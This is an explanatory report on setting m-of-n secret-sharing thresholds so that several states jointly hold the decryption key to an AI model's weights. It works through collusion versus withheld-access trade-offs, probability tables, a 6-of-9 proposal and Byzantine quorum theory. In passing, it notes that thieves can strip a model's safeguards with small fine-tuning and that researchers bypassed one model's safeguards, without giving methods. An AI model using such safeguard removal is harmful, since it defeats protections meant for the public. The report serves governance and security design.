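# Choosing m-of-n quorum thresholds for multinational custody of AI model weights

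## Splitting the key to an AI model's weights among several states

Multinational custody of AI model weights is a proposed arrangement in which several states jointly guard an advanced AI model so that none of them can use or release it alone. The states encrypt the model's weights and split the decryption key into n pieces, one for each state. Any m pieces are enough to decrypt the weights, while fewer than m reveal nothing about the key. Cryptographers call this an m-of-n threshold.

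Choosing m is difficult because a high m makes it hard for a few states to open the model secretly, but also lets a few states block everyone else from opening it. No such arrangement for AI weights is known to exist, so the evidence on how to choose m comes from theory, written proposals, and institutions that face a similar choice about other things.

### Why a copy of the weights is a copy of the model

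A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training uses an enormous amount of computation to adjust these numbers until the model does its tasks well. The program that runs them is short by comparison. Anyone with the weights, that program and enough suitable chips can run the model.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, the RAND research institute and others, describes the weights as the end product of hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and engineering. A thief who copies the file gets the model's capabilities without repeating the research. Many of the model's restrictions are also in the weights, and the thief can strip them out with a relatively small number of further training examples while leaving the abilities intact. The result is a permanently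 unrestricted version that the thief can pass on, whereas tricking a hosted model with a clever prompt produces only a temporary lapse.

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can patch or withdraw it, but once the weights are available for download, there is no way to roll back all existing copies, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People who have stored the file locally can host it again elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have recalled it. States that wrongly refuse to unlock a model can change their minds a week later, though the delay may do serious harm, but they cannot reverse a mistaken decision to publish one.

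### Why states might want guaranteed access

If irreversibility were the only concern, the states could set m as high as possible or delete the file. But states that share custody presumably also want to be able to use the model when they need it. Events in June 2026 showed that foreign users of a commercial model have little assurance of such access.

On June 9, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both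 models for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic responded that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Commerce Department's export-control powers under a 2018 statute as the most likely legal basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reports that earlier US controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware. Martin also cites the *New York Times*'s observation that the order could reach Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United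 Kingdom.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. A set of US organizations had received approval on June 26 to use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

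The episode shows what a government can do, but it is only weak evidence of what one will do, because it lasted eighteen days, concerned one company, and arose from a stated worry about misuse rather than a wish to deprive allies. A piece of a decryption key would not have helped a user in Ottawa or London at the time, because the order stopped a service and there was no encrypted file elsewhere to unlock. Custody can guarantee access over one government's objection only if three conditions hold: copies of the encrypted file exist outside that government's reach, enough chips to run the model are also outside its reach, and m is low enough for the remaining states to unlock the file without the objector.

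### Encrypting the weights once and splitting only the key

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which is unwieldy to divide. The usual solution in cryptography is to encrypt the whole file once, with a fast standard cipher, under a single key of about 32 bytes, called the *weight key*. The encrypted file is useless without this key, so every participating state can keep a complete copy, and no state loses the model if one data center is destroyed. Only the key needs to be split. Each piece of it is a *share*, and a *holder* is a state, or the body acting for it, that keeps one share.

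States could instead split the model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) discusses "model splitting", in which each party holds a separate subset of the parameters. This has two drawbacks for custody. Restoring the model requires every part, so losing one blocks everyone unless the parties store duplicates. Each party also holds a real piece of the model and could try to reconstruct the rest. Martic and colleagues (2018) studied how much computing that would take.

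Simply cutting the key itself into pieces has similar faults. If three holders each have a third of a 256-bit key, any two of them together are missing only about 85 bits, which is a far smaller search than the full key would require. Recovering the key without a search still requires all three to cooperate. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme with neither fault.

Shamir's scheme uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. To let any two of three holders recover a key, the scheme sets the key as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line.

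Here is the scheme with a toy key of 7. All arithmetic is modulo 13, meaning that only the remainder after division by 13 counts, so 17 becomes 4 and −3 becomes 10. Whoever splits the key, the *dealer*, picks a slope at random from 0 to 12. Suppose it comes out as 5. The line is

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 13)

and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 12.
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 17, which is 4.
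- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 22, which is 9.

Suppose holders 1 and 3 combine their shares. From x = 1 to x = 3, the value goes from 12 to 9, a change of −3, or 10 modulo 13. Dividing by the two steps gives a slope of 5. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the key, 12 − 5 = 7. The other two pairs of holders would recover the same key.

Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from its share alone. A key of 0 would fit the share if the slope were 12, a key of 1 would fit if the slope were 11, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the thirteen candidates. Since the dealer drew the slope at random, holder 1 has no reason to favor any candidate. This depends on using remainders, because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, holder 1 could infer from a share of 12 at x = 1 that the key is below 12.

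For larger thresholds the line becomes a curve. A threshold of m uses a polynomial of degree m − 1, because m points fix such a polynomial and m − 1 points do not:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the weight key, p is a prime number larger than both n and any possible key, and the dealer draws the coefficients a₁ to aₘ₋₁ at random from 0 to p − 1. Holder i receives f(i). Any m holders recover the key from their shares as

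s = Σᵢ f(i) · ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ j / (j − i) (mod p)

where i and j run over the cooperating holders and division means multiplication by the inverse modulo p. For holders 1 and 3 in the toy case this gives 12 · 3/2 − 9 · 1/2 = 27/2. Modulo 13, 27 is 1, and half of 1 is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14 = 1.

With m − 1 shares, every value of the key s fits equally well, so no amount of computing power, even a quantum computer, can recover it from those shares. The cipher that protects the weights has no such guarantee. The scheme also offers no protection for the time before the split. The dealer has seen the key and the developer has had the unencrypted weights, so a copy left with either makes the threshold irrelevant. Nor does the plain scheme include a test for false shares. If a holder submits a wrong number, the reconstructed key will be wrong, and the others cannot tell from it who was responsible.

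### Release and blocking coalitions

A *release coalition* is any group of holders large enough to unlock the weights, which under a plain threshold means at least m of them. A *blocking coalition* is any group large enough to prevent unlocking. A group can block when fewer than m holders remain outside it, so it needs at least n − m + 1 members. With a two-of-three threshold, two holders can release the weights and two can block release. With six of nine, six can release and four can block. The minimum sizes of the two coalitions always add up to n + 1, so for a given n, raising m by one reduces the number of holders needed to block by one.

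Shamir's formula works with any sufficient number of shares, regardless of why their holders contribute them. A release coalition can combine its shares to fulfill a properly approved request, but it can also combine them outside the agreed procedure, which is *collusion*. A holder that fails to contribute to an authorized request is *withholding*, whether its government has refused, it has lost the share, or its systems are down. If enough holders withhold at the same time, the others are locked out, whatever the reason.

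### What the quorum controls once it has agreed

Reuel and colleagues use the term *shared model governance* for distributing control over a model so that training or running it requires the agreement of all parties. Taken literally, this is an n-of-n threshold, which lets any single holder block either activity. A threshold below n relaxes the requirement. The holders may be agreeing to any of three different acts, which leave them with very different amounts of control afterwards.

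The holders can rebuild the key by bringing m shares to one computer, which then decrypts the weights. Existing software can do this, and a laptop can split or recover a 32-byte key in a fraction of a second. However, whoever controls that computer can copy the key and the weights, and from then on needs nobody's permission to use them. If the computer is in one member's data center, approving the decryption amounts to trusting that member indefinitely.

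**Authorizing secure hardware to run the model.** The weights are decrypted only inside a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before sending its share of the key, each holder would request an *attestation* from the chip, a cryptographic proof of which program it is running. If the program is the agreed one, the holder sends its share over an encrypted channel. The protected area rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and outputs only the model's answers to queries. If the agreed program erases the key at the end of each session, the holders must approve each new session.

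The components exist in 2026, but they are not yet secure enough for custody among states. Major cloud providers sell trusted execution environments, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, are working to use them for AI models in production. But even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Engineers did not design these systems to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. In joint custody, the adversary could well be the government of the country where the machine is located, which would have physical possession of it and ample time to attack it. The chip vendor also manages the hardware's own keys by default. Unless the states replaced that arrangement, a vendor under one holder's jurisdiction might be able to bypass the quorum.

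Gekker and colleagues propose a sturdier device, the *secure weight module*, which would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with a minimal interface. They suggest it could support multilateral verification, a use close to multinational custody. They expect the full module to be several years from production, and leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against state-level attackers would alone take 18 months to four years. Even a perfect module would not stop a user with enough access from training a second model to imitate the first from its answers, a technique called distillation.

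**Computing on shares.** In this approach nobody assembles the weights. Under *secure multi-party computation*, the developer splits every weight, not just the key, into shares, and the holders' computers exchange messages to produce an answer without any of them seeing the whole model. A related method, *homomorphic encryption*, runs the model while it is still encrypted, and reading the result requires the parties' private keys. Either method would give the holders the tightest control of the three approaches, because withdrawing cooperation stops the model at the next query. Both methods are slow. Reuel and colleagues cite a slowdown of about a hundredfold for state-of-the-art encrypted deep learning, based on studies from 2019 to 2023. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds takes nearly seventeen minutes. Enough holders must also stay online for every answer, so a network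 outage has the same effect as a refusal to cooperate. Routine use with a frontier model remains a research direction, but the approach might suit small models or rare questions that are worth the wait.

The only version that states could adopt immediately with confidence in the mathematics gives them the least control after the first approval. This is a reason to choose m carefully if they adopt it, and to treat the choice of threshold for secure hardware as a separate question.

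### The nine-founder example

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 26, 2026) gives the most concrete published sketch of such a custody rule. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note's author, William MacAskill, is a senior research fellow there and was formerly an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford (Forethought, *William MacAskill*). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organization set up in the 1960s.

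The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. MacAskill chooses them because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the semiconductor supply chain, which gives them leverage. He leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member, and he leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He concedes that the group does not represent most of the world's population but argues that it may be the only feasible one.

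"If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, and decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of nine. The main text does not specify that these are parts of a key, but a footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method, so the natural reading is a 6-of-9 threshold on the weight key. This rule counts each founder equally, although the same proposal weights votes by investment and gives the United States 52% of them.

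MacAskill says the scheme is meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as taking full control of the data centers after the project has created AGI. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, the United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights. Any six of the other eight founders could also decrypt them without the United States, though he does not discuss this. They would be able to run the model because the plan places half of the project's computing power outside the United States. On paper, the scheme meets the conditions for guaranteed access that foreign users lacked in June 2026, provided that the other founders also hold copies of the encrypted file.

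MacAskill presents his proposal as a sketch. He describes the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, says he does not currently plan to continue the line of research it was written for, and expects the proposal to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The membership is also illustrative, since in one place he introduces the four semiconductor countries with "e.g.". He does not argue for two thirds over any other fraction, or specify whether six founders would be handing over a key permanently or approving one session on secure hardware. But the proposal names nine states and a specific threshold, so readers can calculate the threshold's effects, which they cannot do with vaguer proposals.

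## The trade-off between collusion and withheld access

We can compare some of the alternatives to Forethought's six-of-nine quorum just by counting, without estimating how likely any state is to misbehave.

Suppose the founders want to survive collusion by any c holders and withholding by any w holders. The colluders must fall short of the threshold, so m has to be at least c + 1. The holders who remain after w withhold must still reach it, so m can be at most n − w. Together,

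c + 1 ≤ m ≤ n − w

and a whole number m fits in that range only if n ≥ c + w + 1.

Better cryptography cannot remove the requirement that n exceed c + w. If n were only c + w, the c holders left after w withheld would have to be able to unlock the weights, yet the same c must be unable to unlock them by colluding. *Communication Efficient Secret Sharing* (Huang, Langberg and colleagues, 2015) proves the bound for every scheme that protects against all groups of these sizes. The secret can be at most n − w − c times as large as one share, so its size must be zero unless n exceeds c + w. Shamir's scheme reaches the limit exactly, since a threshold of m tolerates m − 1 colluders and n − m withholders, which add up to n − 1.

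With nine founders, the numbers of colluders and withholders that a threshold can survive add up to eight. A 5-of-9 threshold survives four colluders and four withholders, 6-of-9 survives five and three, and 7-of-9 survives six and two. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, recommended the even split for storing keys, with n = 2m − 1. The owner can then recover the key after losing m − 1 pieces, while opponents who have seen all but one of the remaining pieces cannot. He also warned that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that "can paralyze the activities of the group".

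A hostile government counts toward both c and w, because it can join a plot one month and refuse a legitimate request the next. If f governments are hostile in this way and another g are only offline, then c = f and w = f + g, so the condition becomes n ≥ 2f + g + 1. A 6-of-9 threshold can handle three hostile governments if the other six all respond, or two hostile governments and one outage. Its protection against five colluders is of little use against such governments, because four of them could already block access for everyone else by refusing requests.

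### The cryptologists who required every share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for encryption researchers, split the key for its 2025 leadership election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the tally, so w = 0. According to Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, voting for three directors and four officers ran from October 17 to November 16. Two trustees then uploaded their decryption shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, so the tally could not be decrypted. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

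Nobody could decrypt the result, so the IACR voided the election and ran it again from November 21 to December 20 with the same candidates and voters. It adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and written procedures for trustees, and replaced Yung, who had resigned.

The IACR had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* observes that collusion had apparently seemed a much greater risk to these professionals than locking themselves out. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira had already pointed out in *REACTIVE* that under the simple key-generation method in Helios, the voting software the IACR used, losing any one key prevents the count. They also described an easy remedy for three trustees around a table. Each gives a copy of their key to the neighbor on the left, so that any two of them hold all three keys.

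The new rule removed the old protection against collusion between two trustees, a risk that a reader asked about in a comment on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees were too few to protect against two colluders and also tolerate one lost key. Doing both requires at least four trustees, with a 3-of-4 threshold.

Suppose each trustee independently had a 1% chance of losing their share of the key and a 1% chance of colluding. Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 would cut the chance of a lockout from about 3% to 0.03%, and raise the chance of successful collusion from one in a million to about three in 10,000. That looks like a good trade for an election. The IACR's lockout set it back only a month, but states that permanently lost the weight key would have to train the model again unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy.

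### Chances for nine independent holders

Counting treats every combination of failures within the limits as survivable and everything beyond them as fatal. It cannot distinguish a remote danger from a likely one. For that, let p be the chance that a given holder would join an improper attempt to unlock the weights, and q the chance that it would withhold from a given authorized request. If holders act independently, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the chance that at least m collude:

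A(m) = Σₖ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

and the chance that a request fails is the chance that at least n − m + 1 withhold:

B(m) = Σₖ (n choose k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n − m + 1 to n

Here "n choose k" is the number of different groups of k holders that can be formed from n. The table gives both chances for nine holders, using made-up values of p = 5% and q = 10%.

| Threshold | Chance that an improper attempt succeeds | Chance that an authorized request fails |
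|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 37% | 1 in a billion |
| 2 of 9 | 7.1% | 8.2 in 100 million |
| 3 of 9 | 0.84% | 3.0 in a million |
| 4 of 9 | 0.064% | 64 in a million |
| 5 of 9 | 33 in a million | 0.089% |
| 6 of 9 | 1.2 in a million | 0.83% |
| 7 of 9 | 2.6 in 100 million | 5.3% |
| 8 of 9 | 3.4 in 10 billion | 23% |
| 9 of 9 | 2 in a trillion | 61% |

Under unanimity, most requests would fail even though each founder is 90% reliable. Requiring only one founder's consent would make access almost certain, but would leave a better than one-in-three chance that some founder could release the model improperly. Raising the threshold from six to seven makes improper release about 45 times less likely, but increases the chance that a request fails from one in 120 to one in 19.

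Electrical relays have the same structure. They can stick closed and conduct when they should not, or stick open and fail to conduct when they should. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) models a system that works only if fewer than k components fail closed and fewer than n − k + 1 fail open. In a custody quorum, k is the size of a release coalition and n − k + 1 is the size of a blocking coalition.

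Unlike relays, though, governments conspire. A state is more likely to join an improper release once its allies have, so the very small numbers in the middle column are the least reliable.

### The threshold with the smallest expected loss

The table alone does not determine the best threshold, because raising the threshold always improves one column and worsens the other. Mouallem and Eyal (2023) prove a general version of this in *Asynchronous Authentication* for systems that identify a user by a set of credentials. For any two rules for combining the credentials, except trivial rules that ignore them all, either both succeed in exactly the same situations or each succeeds in some situation where the other fails. Ranking rules that differ in this way requires estimating how likely the situations are, and a custodian who cares more about one failure than the other must also specify how much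 more.

So let R be the loss from an improper release and D the loss from one denied request. The expected loss is

L(m) = R · A(m) + D · B(m)

Going from m to m + 1 helps only in the case where exactly m holders would have colluded, and hurts only in the case where exactly n − m withhold. The number of possible groups is the same in both cases and cancels out. Raising the threshold therefore pays when

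R/D > [(1 − q)/p]ᵐ · [q/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻ᵐ

For nine holders with p = 5% and q = 10%, raising the threshold from five to six is worthwhile if R/D exceeds 18⁵ × (0.1/0.95)⁴, or about 232. Raising it from six to seven is worthwhile only if R/D exceeds about 39,700. Six of nine is therefore the best choice if an improper release would be between 232 and 39,700 times as bad as a denied request. *Qualitative properties of profit-making k-out-of-n systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) characterizes the optimal threshold for this kind of problem in general, with independent components and unequal losses from the two kinds of system failure.

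The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p, keeping q at 10%. Each entry is the range of R/D over which that threshold is best.

| Threshold | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.8 to 690 | 0.008 to 1.4 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 5 of 9 | 690 to 615,000 | 1.4 to 232 | 0.1 to 9 |
| 6 of 9 | 615,000 to 548 million | 232 to 39,700 | 9 to 729 |
| 7 of 9 | 548 million to 488 billion | 39,700 to 6.8 million | 729 to 59,000 |

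The ranges are wide, which helps because nobody can say whether an improper release would be 1,000 or 5,000 times as bad as a refusal. In the middle column, a tenfold error in R/D changes the best threshold by at most one step. Errors in p matter more. If the chance of collusion is 10% rather than 1%, the R/D at which a threshold of six becomes better than five drops from 615,000 to 9. Founders who agree about the stakes could therefore still disagree about the threshold if they trust one another to different degrees.

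If the two failures are equally bad, the best threshold in the middle column is four of nine, which is less than a majority. Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, weighs them equally because a wallet's owner loses the money either way. In his model, each key is safe, lost, leaked so that both the owner and an attacker have it, or stolen so that only the attacker has it. Here, a lost key corresponds to a state that withholds, a leaked key to one that colludes but still answers legitimate requests, and a stolen key to one that colludes and withholds.

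Eyal searched all 18 possible rules for three keys and found that the common any-two-of-three rule is best in many settings. When each key has a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of a leak, that rule fails 1.45% of the time. When loss is much more likely than a leak, accepting any one key is best, and in the opposite case requiring all three is best.

The inputs to such calculations are poor even for wallets. Eyal calls studies of how often people lose or leak keys "critically missing", although lost and stolen cryptocurrency keys are common. The inputs are better for data storage. The PASIS project at Carnegie Mellon University, described in O'Reilly's *Decentralized Storage*, studied the trade-off between security, availability and performance when an operator spreads data over independent machines. *Selecting the right data distribution scheme for a survivable storage system* (2001) shows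 that no scheme is right for all systems, and offers a way to map the options for a particular one. Chaitanya, Vijayakumar and colleagues, in *Middleware for a Re-configurable Distributed Archival Store Based on Secret Sharing*, recommend secret sharing for archives partly because it gives measurable guarantees of availability. An operator can estimate a disk's failure rate by watching thousands of similar disks, but there is no such population of governments holding shares of a model. The 5% and 10% above were chosen only for convenience.

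### A release happens once, requests keep coming

A single improper release is enough to do permanent damage, whereas guaranteed access has to work every time. Under a 6-of-9 quorum, each request has a 0.83% chance of failing. If the founders make one request a month for ten years, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. If someone attempted an improper release on each of the same 120 occasions, the chance that any attempt would succeed is about one in 7,200.

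R already includes the permanence of a release, so permanence does not justify a higher threshold. The best threshold also depends on how often each kind of occasion arises, which can favor a lower one. If opportunities for collusion arise a times a year and authorized requests b times, the ratio to look up in the table is about aR/(bD), as long as a successful release remains unlikely. If a release is 1,000 times as bad as one denial and there is one request for every opportunity for collusion, the best threshold in the 5% column is six. With 100 requests for every opportunity, the ratio falls to 10 and the best threshold is five. A model that states consult routinely therefore needs a lower m than one they keep for emergencies, unless the emergencies make each denial correspondingly worse.

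This assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. Some outages end quickly, so a request that can wait a day can be tried again. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, two independent attempts would both fail only about seven times in 100,000. A government that refuses on principle will probably refuse again the next day, so retrying helps much less against deliberate withholding.

Stolen shares are worse, because they accumulate. A spy who copies one founder's share this year can keep it until they obtain five more. If each share has a 5% chance of theft per year and the founders never replace any, each share has a 40% chance of having been stolen after ten years. The chance that a thief has at least six of the nine is then about 10%. If old copies became worthless at the end of each year, the risk over the whole decade would be about one in 87,000. Raising the threshold to seven helps much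 less, leaving a 2.6% risk after ten years. Shamir proposed reissuing the pieces frequently, so that an attacker cannot combine pieces from different editions.

Shares can also be lost permanently. In *How to Keep a Secret Alive*, Chaum considers trustees who will never again take part in recovering a key, for example because a disaster has destroyed their computers. He notes that even when enough trustees remain, the survivors may gain considerable power from their ability to prevent recovery. In the nine-founder example, 0.83% of requests fail when all nine shares are intact, 3.8% after one permanent loss, 15% after two, and 47% after three. After the third loss, every remaining founder has an unintended veto. Chaum proposes letting a quorum replace lost trustees while enough trustees remain to form one.

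### More holders at the same fraction

The founders could also change n. The table below shows the effect of adding holders of the same quality while keeping the threshold at two thirds. The last column assumes a request so controversial that each holder has a 40% chance of withholding.

| Threshold | Improper attempt succeeds (p = 5%) | Request fails (q = 10%) | Request fails (q = 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
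| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% | 35% |
| 4 of 6 | 86 in a million | 1.6% | 46% |
| 6 of 9 | 1.2 in a million | 0.83% | 52% |
| 12 of 18 | 3.4 in a trillion | 0.12% | 63% |

With a two-thirds quorum, a larger group is safer against collusion, but whether it is also better able to act depends on how reliable the holders are. As the group grows, the share of holders who respond tends to be closer to its average. A larger group is therefore more likely to reach the quorum if an average of 90% respond, and less likely to reach it if an average of 60% do.

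*Optimal Information-Dispersal for Increasing the Reliability of a Distributed Service* (Sun and Shieh, 1997) proves that, for a file spread over n servers with m/n fixed, the chance of recovering the file tends to certainty as n grows if each server's reliability exceeds m/n, and to zero if it falls short. A large group of custodians can therefore be safe from both collusion and withheld access if m/n lies between p, the chance that a custodian colludes, and 1 − q, where q is the chance that a custodian withholds its share. Enlarging a small group can still make access less reliable. Sun and Shieh calculate that going from 1-of-2 to 2-of-4 improves reliability only if each server works more than two thirds of the time, although anything above half is enough for recovery to approach certainty as n grows.

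However, there is no particular reason to keep the fraction m/n fixed as n grows. In the loss formula, a larger R/D raises the best threshold by a number of holders that does not grow with n. If a release is 1,000 times as bad as a denial, with p = 5% and q = 10%, the best thresholds are 6 of 9, 10 of 18 and 18 of 36. Under these assumptions, two thirds suits the nine founders, but keeping that fraction with 18 holders would cause more failed requests than the remaining risk of collusion justifies.

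*Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems (subject to 2 failure modes)* (1991) shows that, in the same idealized setting, no pair of threshold and group size maximizes expected profit, so for any choice some larger group does better. This would be a reason to recruit every willing state if new members were as dependable as the old ones and cost nothing to include.

Adding members can help even if they are somewhat less reliable than the existing ones. In one of Eyal's comparisons, where each key has a 1% chance of theft, a wallet with seven keys that each have a 3% chance of loss fails about ten times less often than a wallet with three keys that each have a 1% chance of loss. Mouallem and Eyal likewise find that adding a few easily lost credentials to a wallet can reduce its failure rate by orders of magnitude. If the nine founders added a tenth holder that would never collude but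 answered only half of all requests, and kept the threshold at six, the chance of a failed request would drop from 0.83% to 0.46% and improper release would be no more likely.

Adding a member helps less if that member might both collude and withhold access. Eyal finds that when theft of keys, which combines both failures, is the only danger, adding one key to an odd number of keys brings no improvement. This follows from the counting condition, since surviving f such failures takes 2f + 1 holders, and going from an odd number to the next even number does not raise f. With two identical keys and some risk of theft, it can be best to ignore one of them. With four, the best rule often requires either the fourth key and any one other, or the first three together. This is the same as a 3-of-5 threshold in which one holder has two shares, even though all four keys are equally trustworthy.

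These gains from size depend on holders failing independently, and Eyal leaves open the case where failures are linked. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees typically use identical software and often just press the buttons they are told to press. If a tenth founder kept its share in the same vendor's device as the other nine, a single flaw in that device could expose or destroy all ten shares.

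## What fault-tolerance theory says about quorum size

The counts so far assume that a hostile government either joins a plot or withholds its share. It could also lie, by submitting a false share or by signing one order with some founders and a contradictory order with others. Computer scientists use the term *Byzantine fault* for a failure in which a participant may do anything. Many systems designed to survive such faults act only when about two thirds of their members agree. That rule solves a problem that unlocking a file does not have, even though six of nine is exactly two thirds.

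### Three generals and a traitor

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport studied processors that each have a value, such as a clock reading, and must all end up with the same list of values. A faulty processor can send different values to different recipients. They proved that n processors can always reach agreement despite f faulty ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Lamport later wrote in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault.

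In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the result as a story. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

Suppose there are two lieutenants. The first hears "attack" from the commander, but the second tells him that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

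With a third lieutenant, the lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. The loyal ones then act alike, whichever of the four generals is the traitor. In general, more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal, and the messages must go through f + 1 rounds, where f is the number of traitors. Nine founders, two of them hostile, would need three rounds and at most 336 messages per order, which is practical.

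Traitors gain an advantage by misreporting what someone else said, and signatures prevent this. If the commander has to sign his orders and sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other, the lieutenants can compare the signed orders and see that he is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages make the problem solvable with any number of traitors, provided the generals can tell when a message is missing. Governments that share custody would surely sign their messages, so this argument for two thirds does not apply to them. The need to detect missing messages leads to another argument for two thirds that might apply.

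### Why two quorums must overlap

Suppose the founders are choosing a new list of holders under a 5-of-9 rule. Four sign list A in good faith, another four sign list B, and the ninth signs both, so each list has the five signatures it needs. Comparing all the signatures before acting would reveal the double signature. But if messages can take an unknown time to arrive, neither group can tell whether the silent founders have refused, signed something else or lost their connection, so each may act before it discovers the double signature.

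The remedy is to make quorums so large that any two of them share an honest member, who will not sign both lists. Two groups of m have 2m places between them and only n holders to fill them, so at least 2m − n holders belong to both. If up to f holders are hostile, an honest common member is certain only if

2m − n ≥ f + 1

The others must also be able to form a quorum when all f hostile holders stay silent, so

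m ≤ n − f

Together these give n + f + 1 ≤ 2m ≤ 2n − 2f, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1.

With nine holders, two of them hostile, the first condition requires m to be at least 6 and the second requires it to be at most 7, so m can be 6 or 7. If three of the nine are hostile, m would have to be at least 7 and at most 6, so no threshold works.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains the same bound for a service running on several computers connected by a network like the internet. The service must be able to proceed after n − f replies. The f computers that did not reply may be honest but slow, in which case f of the replies could be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f. In the protocol, every request has a sequence number, and an honest computer never endorses two different requests for the same number. States would need to follow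 the same rule, because the overlap gives no protection if the honest holder in it loses track of what it has signed, or if its next government disregards the signature.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, call these *dissemination quorums* and use them for signed records. A hostile member can hide a signed record, such as the revocation of a compromised key, but cannot alter it without detection. One honest member in the overlap is therefore enough to reveal the record.

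Quorums must overlap more when records are unsigned. Up to f members might be lying, so anyone who asks a quorum what the group decided can trust only an answer that at least f + 1 members give. The overlap must therefore contain f + 1 honest members in addition to as many as f liars, which means 2m − n ≥ 2f + 1. Combined with m ≤ n − f, this gives n ≥ 4f + 1. Malkhi and Reiter call these *masking quorums*. Tolerating two liars requires at least nine holders. With nine, the threshold must be exactly seven, though it can be six if the founders sign and number their decisions.

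These formulas assume that every faulty holder may lie, although outages are probably more common than lies. *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) sets separate limits for the two. Its system keeps working through up to u failures in total, of which at most r involve wrong messages rather than missing ones. It needs 2u + r + 1 computers to agree on the order of requests, but only u + r + 1 to carry them out. With u = 3 and r = 2, agreement takes nine computers and a quorum of six. A 6-of-9 rule can therefore keep producing consistent decisions with two holders lying and a third offline. Under a 7-of-9 rule, the same three holders could block every decision by staying silent.

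### Slow holders and unwilling holders

On an *asynchronous* network, where delays have no known limit, a holder that refuses to answer looks the same as one whose answer is late. Lamport and colleagues point out that the only way to detect a missing message is to set a time limit, which requires a known maximum delay and roughly synchronized clocks.

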